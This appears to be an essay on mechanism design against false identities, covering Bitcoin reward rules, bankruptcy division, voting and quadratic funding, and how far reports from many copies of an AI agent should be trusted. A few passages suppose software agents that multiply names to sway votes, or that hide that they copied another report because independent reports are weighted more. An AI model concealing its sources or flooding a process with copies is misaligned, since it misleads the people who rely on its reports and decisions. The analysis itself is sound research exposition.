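- Budget balance: the rewards add up to the whole amount on offer.
- Sybil-proofness: no miner gains by dividing her hash rate among several names.
- Collusion-proofness: no group can merge, share the proceeds in proportion to hash rate, and leave every member better off.

The proof starts with miners who have one unit of hash rate each. They are identical and the whole reward must be paid out, so if there are nine, each gets 1/9. If one miner with four units replaces four of them, she must get exactly 4/9. If she got less, she would split into four one-unit names and collect 1/9 with each. If she got more, the four small miners would have gained by merging into her. By symmetry, the other five share the rest equally. With two large miners, splitting one leads back to the case with one large miner, so the same argument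 fixes her share. Repeating this step covers any number of large miners.

Chen and colleagues found that, under a somewhat stricter condition on merging, a system that may withhold part of the reward can also scale everyone's proportional share down by a common factor. That factor may rise as the total hash rate grows but can't fall, because if it fell, a lone miner could earn more by switching off a machine.

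Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, reached much the same result. They showed that a protocol must have Bitcoin's reward scheme if its miners are anonymous and gain nothing by consolidating or by assuming fake identities.

In practice, miners still merge. When Chen and colleagues wrote, the largest mining pool had about 20% of Bitcoin's hash rate. Bitcoin's proportional lottery gives each block reward to a single miner, and a small miner might wait decades for her first payment. Two equal miners who join forces win twice as often and each take half the prize. Their average income is the same but steadier, so anyone who dislikes risk will prefer it. If miners are risk-averse, no lottery for the whole reward can satisfy the conditions. A protocol can satisfy them by dropping the lottery and paying every miner her fraction of each reward, which gives her the steady income she would otherwise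 get from a pool.

### The same rule for creditors

Economists studied this problem long before Bitcoin, when they looked at how to divide a bankrupt firm's remaining money among its creditors. A bank can spread its claim over subsidiaries, and a married couple can file as one creditor. The Talmudic rule, a classic method of division, can reward either tactic. When the money covers no more than half of all claims, the rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half her claim. With $400 to divide among claims of $100, $200, $300 and $400, the largest creditor gets $125. If she files as two creditors with claims of $200 each, she gets $175 in total. When there is more money, the rule equalises losses instead, up to half of each claim, and creditors can gain by merging. With $700 to divide, the two smallest creditors get about $167 between them if they file separately,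 or $200 if they file jointly.

In *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, de Frutos (1999) proved that only the proportional rule prevents creditors from gaining by either merging or splitting their claims. An earlier theorem by O'Neill had also required symmetry and some continuity, but de Frutos showed that these are unnecessary. Symmetry, for example, follows from the other requirements, because a creditor who would do better under another name could split her claim and use that name. In *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) showed that when claims are positive rational numbers, requiring that identical creditors can't gain by merging or splitting is enough to single out the proportional rule.

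### What has to be measurable

These theorems require contributions to be measurable and additive, so that nine machines count as nine under any number of names. A creditor's claim is documented, whereas a miner's hash rate has to be inferred from the puzzles she solves. Chen and colleagues describe a protocol that estimates each miner's hash rate by counting her solutions to an easier version of the Bitcoin puzzle. With enough solutions, the protocol could approximate almost any reward rule, including the square-root rule, so the case for proportional payment rests on incentives and not on what a blockchain can compute. Their analysis leaves out miners who might gain by withholding solutions.

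Much of the work people would want from software agents has no such measure. If a company pays per bug report, an agent can split one finding into three reports, or two copies can file the same finding separately. Mining avoids this because two machines make different guesses, so their efforts add up.

The proportional rule also doesn't discourage copying. If Ada buys a fifth machine and runs another copy of her agent on it, her share rises from 4/9 to 5/10 because she is doing more work, which the rule is meant to reward.

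### The price of proportionality

The organiser who wanted to help Cleo cannot do so. Part of the proof makes this plain: with one four-unit miner and five one-unit miners, Sybil-proofness alone forces the large miner's share up to at least 4/9, given symmetry and full payment. Even an organiser who doesn't mind merging can't give the small miners more than their proportional share. Control goes the same way as the money. Bitcoin's record of past transactions is safe if the majority of computing power follows the protocol, however many or few people own it. (Quadratic funding, which tops up donations in a way that favours many small donors, has the same weakness.)

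The designer has more rules to choose from when the list of participants is fixed. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) studied participants who cannot add names but can transfer claims to one another. Suppose three creditors claim $1, $3 and $3, and $6 is to be divided as equally as possible without paying anyone more than her claim. They get $1, $2.50 and $2.50. If the second creditor first transfers $1 of her claim to the first, each creditor gets $2, so the first two together get $4 instead of $3.50.

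Ju and colleagues asked which rules prevent any group among three or more listed participants from gaining by such transfers. If the rule pays out all the money and no award is negative, it must give each participant a personal amount that does not depend on her own claim, then divide the remainder in proportion to claims. Equal division is one such rule. For income redistribution, the only rules under which nobody gains by giving income away combine a flat tax with personal lump sums. A government with a reliable register could therefore tax everyone at 30% and pay the proceeds back equally. The register must be reliable because a participant who could freely create names could register one with no income and collect a second lump sum.

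Even finding out whether redistribution is needed is difficult. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. Commentators have put Bitcoin's at 0.88, above that of any country. But Bitcoin's own website advises people to use a new address for each payment, so counting addresses doesn't reveal how many owners there are.

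Yaish and colleagues show that splitting money across accounts can make wealth look either more or less equal, so the measured figure isn't even a lower bound on inequality. Two people with $10 each have a Gini coefficient of 0. If one divides her money into accounts of $9 and $1, the measured coefficient rises to 0.3. Two people with $16 and $4 have a true coefficient of 0.3. If the richer one divides her money into four accounts of $4, the measured coefficient falls to 0, and she avoids a tax on account balances above $5.

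No useful measure of inequality can be Sybil-proof. A measure is Sybil-proof if its value stays the same however people divide their wealth among accounts. One person with $1 could split it into two accounts of 50 cents, or into one of 90 cents and one of 10 cents. A Sybil-proof measure must give both splits the same value, but any reasonable measure of inequality must show more inequality in the second. Since any list of balances might belong to one person, a Sybil-proof measure can depend only on the total. If its value must also stay the same when balances are converted from dollars to cents, it is a constant and cannot measure inequality.

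This definition is strict because it allows any number of false names and requires an exact answer. Yaish and colleagues leave open whether a measure could be approximately right when there are few false names. To use such a measure, an analyst would need to know roughly how many false names there are, but existing methods for detecting them are hard to validate because nobody has a list of the true owners.

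### When the reward is for bringing in others

Referral rewards are harder to protect against splitting than rewards for shared work, because they pay for each place in a chain of recruiters, and a participant can add places by inventing names. In 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest to find ten red weather balloons it had hidden around the United States. The winning team, from MIT, paid $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*, point out that a participant could recruit himself under a false name. A finder who does this collects $3,000, and his real recruiter's payment drops from $1,000 to $500.

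Removing referral payments would not solve the problem, because searchers would then have no reason to recruit competitors. Bitcoin had a similar problem with transaction fees. A computer that receives a transaction with a fee attached has an incentive not to forward it, so that it can collect the fee itself.

Babaioff and colleagues designed a scheme for computers arranged in trees, where each computer passes news of a transaction to *d* others. Every informed computer has the same chance of processing the transaction, and false names don't improve that chance because processing takes computing power. The basic fee is 1, the referral payment is β, and *H* is the length of the longest chain that earns anything. If the winner, the computer that processes the transaction, is at position *l* in the chain, each name before it gets β and the winner gets 1 + (*H* − *l* + 1)β. The winner has no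 reason to add names at the end, since it already receives what it would get by padding the chain to length *H*.

A computer further up can still insert copies of its name before passing the news on. Each copy earns it another β if a descendant wins, but also uses up a place, so the deepest descendants are too far down to earn anything and drop out. For example, if *H* = 3, *d* = 3, β = 1 and everyone below behaves honestly, a computer at the top of a tree has 12 descendants if it adds no names and 3 if it adds one. If 20 computers elsewhere know of the transaction, it earns an average of 16/33, or 0.48, by being honest and 10/24, or 0.42, by adding one false name. If only five others know, it earns 0.89 by being honest and 1.11 by adding the false name. The scheme therefore has to start from enough computers at once. A combined version needs 15 starting points and pays out at most three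 times the basic fee on average, however deep the trees are.

This protection is weaker than strategy-proofness. It relies on participants repeatedly discarding any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and expecting others to do the same. Babaioff and colleagues proved that in trees of three or more levels, no Sybil-proof scheme can make honest relaying the best strategy regardless of what others do. They also assumed regular trees and equally powerful computers, so the scheme does not yet cover an operator with a hundred machines.

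Diffusion auctions add bidding to the problem. The seller knows only a few buyers, who may invite their acquaintances and so create rivals. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers four buyers in a line, with values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, where 1 is the highest possible value. The seller knows only the first buyer. Several earlier mechanisms would give that buyer the item, for a total value of 0.2.

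Their own mechanism picks the winner at random. Each later buyer wins with a probability equal to the amount by which her bid exceeds the best bid before her, and the first buyer gets the remaining probability. Here the four buyers' chances are, in order, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the winner's expected value for the item is 0.72. A later winner pays the average of her own bid and the best earlier one, here 0.3 or 0.7, which goes to the first buyer as a referral reward. The first buyer's expected gain is 0.52, compared with 0.2 if she invites nobody.

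False names gain nothing here because their chances of winning and expected payments add up to those of a single name, as they do under the proportional rule. If the last buyer enters a false name that bids 0.7 just before she bids 1 under her real name, each name wins with probability 0.3. The false name pays 0.55 if it wins and the real name pays 0.85, so her expected total payment is 0.42, the same as under one name.

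The mechanism needs randomness. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work had shown that a Sybil-proof diffusion auction without it can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case if the seller must never lose money. Under their mechanism, the seller earns nothing in the example, although an extension to general networks can give her some revenue. The two buyers in the middle neither gain nor lose by passing on the invitation. The result also depends on knowing a tight upper limit on values. If the limit were 10 instead of 1, the first buyer would keep the item 92% of the time and the expected value would fall to about 0.25. For sales of several units, Zhang and colleagues offer one mechanism that guarantees approximate efficiency and another that is Sybil-proof, but none that does both.

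## How can votes be counted when one voter can cast many?

Unlike a bidder who enters an auction under extra names, a voter who casts extra ballots doesn't risk winning something she has to pay for. Suppose Ada wants option A, while Ben and Cleo want option B. Under majority rule B wins by two votes to one, but if Ada registers two more names, A wins by three to two. Ben can then register two more names of his own, and in the end the result depends on who is willing to register the most names.

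Majority rule between two options works well when each person casts one ballot. It is strategy-proof, because nobody gains by voting for the option she likes less, and if everyone cares equally about the result, it pleases as many people as possible. Organisers of online polls tend to count votes the same way even when one person can vote many times. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of the "New Seven Wonders of the World" poll, where anyone with an email address could vote online. People could also buy extra votes, although getting a second email address was much cheaper.

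### Unanimity or a coin

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) looked for every voting rule that removes the incentive to vote twice. Voters rank the options, and the rule uses the rankings to give each option a probability of winning, regardless of who cast which ballot. He required each rule to have three properties.

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Participation: no voter ever does better by staying at home.
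- False-name-proofness: no voter ever gains by casting additional ballots, whether or not they match her first one.

With two options, these conditions allow very few voting rules. Suppose A and B each have at least one vote. One more ballot for A cannot raise A's chance of winning, because if it did, an A supporter who had already voted would cast it. It cannot lower A's chance either, because if it did, an A supporter who had not yet voted would not vote. So A's chance is the same with one vote as with 100, and the same is true for B. An election at 100 to 1 must therefore have the same odds as one at 1 to 1, and by neutrality those odds are even.

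The rule can vary only in what it does when all the ballots agree. If it picks the option they all name, it is the *unanimity rule*, which tosses a fair coin in every other case. Ada gains nothing from a second ballot under this rule. If nobody else votes for B, her one ballot makes A win. If the others are divided, the outcome is a coin toss whatever she does. If everyone else votes for B, her first ballot for A forces a coin toss and a second changes nothing.

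The published version, *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), proves that, for any number of options, a neutral rule satisfies participation and false-name-proofness if and only if it works as follows. With some fixed probability *k*, the rule ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one ballot and every ballot ranks the same one of the two higher, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them. The unanimity rule is the case with two options and *k* = 0, and a larger *k* only makes the rule less responsive.

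With more than two options, an option that every voter ranks first can still lose. If there are three options, *k* = 0 and every voter ranks A first, A wins if the draw includes it, which happens two times in three. With ten options, A's chance is only one in five. If a single voter in the three-option election ranks A last instead, A's chance falls to one in three, the same as if nobody had voted.

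A rule that elects an option if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise draws lots among all the options, violates participation because a voter can do better by not voting. Suppose Ada likes A best, finds B almost as good and strongly dislikes C, while everyone else ranks B first. If she abstains, B wins. If she votes honestly, she breaks the unanimity and C wins one time in three. Comparing only two options avoids this, because her ballot can then shift the odds only towards the one she prefers.

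More voting rules are possible if they only have to be strategy-proof. For example, a rule can pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, or pick one voter at random and elect her favourite. But if a voter can create as many identities as she likes, she can use them to raise her chance of being picked under the second rule.

A designer also cannot remove the coin flip and keep all three properties. With one ballot for A and one for B, a rule without randomness must favour one of the options or one of the voters. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that any such rule with the two properties in its title must treat voters alike, and that it cannot also be neutral if voters may rank the options in any order.

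If the voting rule doesn't have to be neutral, a community can keep its current arrangement unless every voter wants to leave it. Casting extra ballots then helps neither side. This also works for choices along a line, where each voter prefers outcomes closer to her favourite. Suppose a club's budget is $50 and its members would like $60, $70 and $90. Everyone wants an increase, so the budget rises to $60, the smallest increase that anyone asked for. The member who wants $90 can't change this by voting a hundred times. But if even one member wanted $40, the budget would stay at $50.

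### Making ballots cost something

Conitzer's theorem assumes that additional ballots are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume instead that a voter's first ballot is free and each further one costs her at least *c*, in money or effort. There are two options, and the unit of measurement is what it is worth to a voter to have her favourite win. Their rule still follows a unanimous vote. Otherwise, an option that leads by *d* votes wins with probability

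1/2 + *c* · *d*,

or with certainty once this reaches 1. An extra ballot can then raise the favourite's chance by no more than *c*, which is at most what the ballot costs. If *c* is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 to 2 wins 65% of the time, one that leads by 5 to 2 wins 95% of the time, and in a contested vote a lead of four is enough for certainty. No neutral rule that satisfies participation and false-name-proofness can follow the majority more closely, because a tie has to be even and each vote beyond it can add at most *c*.

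Chance affects the outcome only when the lead is below 1/(2*c*), which is 50 votes if *c* is 0.01. Such a narrow lead is rare in a large electorate. Even if a million people each vote by tossing a coin, the lead will be under 50 votes only about 4% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer proved that the probability of electing the majority's choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Their later paper, *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014), allows for arbitrary costs of extra identities.

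This is much better than tossing a coin, but how much better depends on the stakes. If a name costs Ada $1 and winning is worth $10 to her, *c* is 0.1. If winning is worth $1 million, *c* is one in a million, and an option that leads by 400,000 votes still loses one time in ten. The designer has to set *c* for the voter who has the most to gain relative to what names cost her. Wagman and Conitzer had in mind the effort of opening an email account, including solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. An agent that can solve the puzzle needs less effort to get each name.

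Voters can also share the cost of extra ballots. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2 to 2. If A's two supporters each cast one extra ballot, A leads 4 to 2 and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter spends 0.15 and gains 0.30. To prevent this, the rule has to give each vote less effect as the group behind it grows, because a larger group can split the cost of a ballot among more people. The best rule that resists such groups gives a side leading 5 to 2 only a 66% chance of winning, compared with 95% before.

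Under the group-proof rule, a larger electorate no longer helps. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter independently prefers A with a fixed probability between a third and two thirds, the rule elects the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in the limit of a large electorate. Charging for ballots therefore works well when voters act alone but badly when they organise.

An organiser can also check identities after the vote, without checking all of them. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure for majority elections. If A leads by 60 to 40, the organiser asks 41 of A's voters to identify themselves. If all 41 do and are different people, A has more real supporters than B has ballots, so A wins. Otherwise the organiser deletes the names for which nobody answered and starts again with the rest. The procedure removes any reason to vote twice, as long as nobody can identify themselves as two people.

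### Reading the social network

Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues (2010) use the links between accounts. Facebook, which polled its users about new terms of use in 2009, has a record of these links. Ada can open fifty accounts and link them to one another however she likes, but Ben and Cleo will probably reject requests from people they don't recognise. Every path from the fake accounts to the rest of the network then runs through Ada's real account.

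The organiser starts with some accounts it knows to be real, and bars from voting every account that would lose its connection to them if one other account were removed. If as many as *k* people might conspire, it bars every account that would lose its connection if *k* others were removed. It must then repeat the test on the remaining accounts, because a barred fake account may have been a link that kept another account in. It stops when the test bars no new accounts.

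People with few friends lose their votes under this method, even if they are genuine. Whole groups may lose theirs too, because many social networks consist of several communities with few links between them, and a small honest community can look like a cluster of fakes. The method also relies on users to reject requests from strangers. If the accounts belong to software agents that accept every request, Ada can easily get the links she needs.

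### Protecting the status quo

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) proposes voting rules for communities that know the maximum share of false voters, or Sybils, but not which voters are false. The status quo is always an option, and the rules have two goals. *Safety* means that Sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. *Liveness* means that the genuine voters can change it if they want to, whatever the Sybils do.

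For a single proposal, the rule is a supermajority that rises with the suspected share of false voters, σ. The proposal passes if it gets more than

1/2 + σ/2

of the votes. In a community with 100 names, of which 20 are false, it needs at least 61 votes. Even if all 20 false names voted for it, the other 41 votes came from genuine voters, and 41 is a majority of 80. If all 20 vote against it, the genuine voters can still pass it with 61 of their 80 votes. The two goals conflict once a third of the names are false, since the threshold is then two thirds and the genuine voters have only two thirds of the votes between them.

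Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, describe the same rule as a simple majority vote with extra virtual votes for the status quo, here 20 of them. This form also suits choices among several options. They then asked what happens when some genuine voters stay away. Write μ for the share of all names that belong to genuine voters who don't vote. If nothing is known about the views of these absentees, they might all support the status quo, and no rule can be both safe and live unless

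3σ + 2μ < 1.

With 10% false names, the community can tolerate up to 35% of its names being idle. Many online votes have far lower turnout than this requires. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, no rule could meet both goals even if there were no false voters. The condition is easier to meet if those who vote are a random sample of the genuine voters. It becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that false names must cast less than a third of the votes, as before.

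According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), relying on the status quo lets these rules avoid earlier impossibility results. They meet different requirements: they aren't neutral, and they don't remove the incentive to cheat. If 50 of the 80 genuine voters support a proposal that needs 61 votes, a supporter with 11 false names can push it through. Safety permits this because most genuine voters wanted the proposal. Safety also permits an opponent with 20 false names to block it.

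The bigger weakness is that where names are free, an attacker can keep registering them until σ, the share of false voters, exceeds a third. The organiser can estimate σ by checking a sample of names. On Moltbook, nearly 99% of the registered names would have been surplus if each owner had one vote. A supermajority rule is therefore useful where something else already keeps most false voters out.

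### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

All the rules so far count how many voters want something, whereas *quadratic voting* is also meant to measure how much they want it. Voters pay for votes with money or with credits from a budget, and *v* votes on one question cost *v*² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the tenth 19. A voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many.

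The rising price applies to each name separately, so with 100 credits Ada can buy 10 votes under one name or 100 votes under a hundred names. By splitting, she pays 1 credit per vote however many she wants, and the number she buys no longer measures how much she cares. If the organiser gives each name its own budget, she also gets more credits. Only a constant price per vote removes any gain from splitting or merging names, for the same reason that only proportional division is safe for rewards, but a constant price lets the richest voters buy the result.

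*Quadratic funding* applies the same idea to donations. A matching fund tops up what people give to a project, so that the project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations:

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

One donor who gives 100 units attracts no match, because (√100)² is 100. If 100 people give one unit each, the project receives 100² = 10,000, of which 9,900 comes from the fund. The formula is meant to favour projects with wide support, but one donor can enter her 100 units under 100 names and attract the same 9,900, provided the fund is unlimited. If she also owns the project, she gets her donation back and keeps the match.

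A limited fund usually scales all matches down in proportion, so the false donors take money from other projects. Suppose the fund has 2,450 units, which is what an honest project with 50 one-unit donors should get. If the project with the 100 false names joins, the honest project's match falls to about 486 units.

Proposed repairs discount donors whose giving is correlated. One of them, pairwise bounding, starts from the fact that the match is a sum over pairs of donors. Two donors who give *x* and *y* to a project add 2√(*xy*) to its match, so 100 names that give one unit each form 4,950 pairs worth 2 units apiece. To apply the discount, the fund adds up √(*xy*) over all the projects that a pair supports. Calling this total *s*, it multiplies the pair's match by

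*M*/(*M* + *s*),

where *M* is a constant that the fund chooses. However much two donors give, they can never attract more than 2*M* together.

With *M* = 1, the discount cuts the match for the 100 false names from 9,900 to 4,950, which is still a large profit. The attacker can increase the profit by adding names, because the discount limits the match for each pair but not the number of pairs. If she spreads the same 100 units over 200 names, each pair receives less, but there are about four times as many pairs, and the match rises to about 13,267.

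This partial protection also reduces funding for honest groups. Suppose 100 villagers each give one unit to the school, one to the clinic and one to the park. Without the discount, the three projects together attract 29,700 units. With it, they attract 7,425, because every pair of villagers supports the same three projects. An attacker with three projects of her own can collect 14,850 by using a separate set of 100 names for each, so that no pair supports more than one. Villagers could avoid the larger discount only by dividing the projects among themselves, which would hide how widely each one is supported.

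A stricter fix is to add up the donations from each social group before taking square roots. The 100 false names then attract no match if the fund treats them as one group, but the 100 villagers also get no match if the fund treats the village as one group. Similarity between donors isn't enough to tell whether they are one person, a conspiracy or neighbours who need the same school.

### When the extra voter is a copy

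These models all take as given who the real voters are. Meir and colleagues divide the electorate into honest voters and Sybils, which include both fakes and duplicates, and define the right outcome only by what the honest voters want. Conitzer's theorem likewise distinguishes a voter's additional ballots from the ballots of other voters. These distinctions are clear enough when one person fills in ten forms.

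They are less clear if her agent makes a copy that later works for someone else or comes to want something different. Suppose each agent in a community of 50 makes one copy, bringing the total to 100. If the copies count as duplicates, half the names are false, and no rule can be both safe and live. If the copies have interests of their own that deserve a vote, there are no false names and a simple majority will do. The ballots are the same in both cases, and none of the theorems can be used to tell which case applies. Whether such copies should have a vote depends partly on who may make them.

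## How much should many copies' reports count?

People pool reports to find out what is true, as well as voting to settle what a group wants. False ballots distort a vote by inventing supporters, but extra reports can mislead even when all of them are honest. Suppose Ada asks an agent to inspect a second-hand server, and it reports a fault. She then starts 31 copies of the agent, and they all report the same fault. She now has 32 reports and must decide how much more confident the extra 31 should make her that the fault is real.

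### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for trusting large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, the first and simplest of those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. A group chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and members err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 90% in a group of nine, and 98% in a group of 25.

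If the 25 members are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy.

People often fail the independence condition too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence conflicts with the condition that each member is usually right. Jurors who hear the same misleading witness tend to make the same mistake, so their votes are not independent. Their votes can be independent if we consider only trials with that same testimony, because the jurors then differ only in their individual mistakes. But most jurors get those trials wrong, so a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

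### The effective number of reports

Correlation puts a number on how much the copies add. Let each of *n* reports be the truth plus an error with variance *v*, and let any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average report adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*²:

(*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*v*) / *n*² = (*v*/*n*) × (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)).

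The average of *m* independent reports has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be just as precise:

*m* = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)).

If ρ is 0.5, Ada's 32 copies are worth 32/16.5 = 1.94 independent reports. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such copies is worth more than 2 independent reports. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, and Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) derives similar limits for sources whose errors follow a joint distribution.

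The formula describes how precise an average is, which is slightly different from how often a majority is right. When one model answers the same question many times, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that accuracy then approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. For example, a model answering yes-or-no questions might be right 60% of the time on eight questions out of ten and 30% of the time on the other two. If it answers each question once, it gets 54% right on average. With enough repetitions, the vote's accuracy levels off at about 80%, because the vote is nearly always right on the eight and nearly always wrong on the two.

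Different models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding any number of similar models would raise this to at most about 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation where models with the same error patterns voted independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

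The panel still beat its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. The best single model matched the panel on this test and beat it on two others, but Kohli could identify that model only because he had the answers. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. The gap may make the models look worse than they are, since a third of the pairs came from those people disagreed on most, and some of the shared errors could be reasonable readings.

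### Repetition or confirmation?

To use the formula, Ada needs to know ρ, and that depends on where the reports came from. If all 32 agents read the same inspection log, their reports mean much less than if each agent tested the server itself. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a preprint, gives a definition of a report that adds nothing. Write Θ for the unknown fact, *R* for the reports Ada already has and *Z* for a new one. The new report is an *epistemic Sybil* if

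*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows *R*. It doesn't depend on who sent the report or how it is worded. A summary or translation of an earlier report is an epistemic Sybil if it adds nothing to that report, even if the agent passes it on in good faith. Two identically worded reports can both be informative if two agents ran separate tests.

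Bara proves that no rule can always tell these cases apart from the content of the reports. Suppose half of all second-hand servers are faulty and an agent's report is right 70% of the time. Ada gets two reports of a fault. If the second agent copied the first, the probability of a fault is still 70%. If the second agent tested the server independently, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

Ada sees the same two reports in both cases, so she has to give the same answer. If she picks 77%, halfway between the two correct answers, she is off by about 7 percentage points in each case. Any other answer is further off in one of them.

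She can do better on average if she knows how common copying is. If half of all second reports are copies, she should put the probability of a fault at about 75% after two reports of one. That estimate is too high when the second report is a copy and too low when it is a real confirmation. If copying becomes more common, the estimate will be too high on average, and an operator who can easily start copies can make copying more common.

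It would also be a mistake to count all reports from one source as a single report. Whatever agents derive from a document cannot together contain more information about Θ than the document does, a consequence of a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. But one agent may overlook something that another notices. In Bara's model, the document gives the truth plus an error with variance σ², and each reader adds a further error with variance ν². If the readers err independently, the average of *m* readings has an error variance of

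σ² + ν²/*m*.

Averaging more readings reduces the readers' errors but not the document's own error. The effective-number formula is exact here, with ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²). Copies with the same weights may also misread a document in the same way. If their reading errors have correlation γ, the variance that remains after any number of readings rises from σ² to σ² + γν².

### One memo, 32 readers

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read memos about invented companies and estimated their quarterly revenue. Each memo stated one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to do some arithmetic. The memos also contained random errors, with a standard deviation of 50 on revenues that averaged about 500.

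The companies had to be fictional because a model rephrasing a memo about a real company may correct it using what it learned in training, which would add new evidence. When the model was given only the invented companies' names, it did much worse than it would have by always guessing the average.

Bara combined the estimates in two ways and checked how often the 95% intervals, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time, did so. The first method treated all the reports as independent. Its intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo, because the intervals shrank while the estimates hardly improved. The second method took into account which memo each report came from, and the share of its intervals that contained the true revenue stayed between 85% and 94%.

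The failure depended on how many memos the reports were based on, not just on the number of reports. Bara also held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of separately generated memos. With one memo, the naive method's coverage was 40.0% and the source-aware method's was 86.0%. With 16 memos, one per report, both reached 92.7%.

The source-aware method was still too confident because it assumed that the model's errors in repeated readings of a memo were independent. On 100 companies not used in the main test, these errors had a correlation of 0.719. Adjusting for this correlation brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. By the effective-number formula, 32 readings of a shared memo would be worth about 2.8 independent reports if the misreadings were independent, but only about 1.2 because they are correlated. Bara decided to test the adjustment only after the simpler model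 had failed, and labels it exploratory.

A last experiment tested whether software could recover the number of sources from how similar the reports looked. Each of 200 companies had four memos, and a set of four reports drew on either one memo or all four. Bara replaced the explanations in the reports with stock text, worded either similarly or dissimilarly, and left the estimates unchanged. A program then grouped reports with similar explanations and counted the groups. The count changed by 1.425 on average when the wording changed, and by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the number of memos went from one to four.

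The second figure is less surprising given that Bara's stock text did not depend on what the model had written, so it contained no trace of the source for the program to find. The experiment shows how easily someone who controls the wording can fool such a program, but it is not a fair test of how well similarity works on ordinary reports. The other results are also narrow because they come from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic on synthetic documents.

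Source-aware methods need someone to record the sources truthfully. If independent reports count for more, an agent has a reason to hide that it copied, and Bara leaves open how to give agents a reason to be honest about their sources. Even honest records would miss some dependence, because two separate documents may repeat an error from a third that nobody recorded.

### Discounting reports that look alike

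Even when nobody knows the sources, a system can give less weight to near-duplicates. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study a news feed that selects posts at random. If every post is equally likely to be selected, a campaign can take over the feed by adding variants of its message. *Clone-robust* weights are meant to prevent this. Every post keeps some chance of appearing, similar posts have similar chances, small edits make little difference, and adding near-copies of a post takes hardly any weight from posts that differ from it by more than a certain amount.

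Their construction needs a measure of distance between posts. For a given radius, it links every pair of posts closer together than that radius and puts posts with the same links into one class. Each class gets an equal share of the weight, which its members split equally. A post's final weight is its average share over all radii from zero to a maximum α.

Two unrelated posts more than α apart each start with half the weight. A campaign then adds nine variants of the first post, all 0.2α from the original and from one another. For the smallest fifth of the radii, all eleven posts count separately, so the campaign's ten posts, including the original, get 10/11 of the weight. For the other radii, those ten posts form one class and get half. Averaged over all radii, the campaign gets 58% of the weight, compared with 91% if every post had the same chance. Its share would stay below 60% even with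 a million variants.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general bound on a campaign's gain that depends on how far apart the variants are, not on how many there are. The bound loosens with the square of the number of posts already in the feed. With 100 posts, it places no limit on the gain unless the variants lie within about α/20,000 of the original. A campaign may gain much less than the bound allows, as in the example, but for large feeds the guarantee covers little beyond exact copies.

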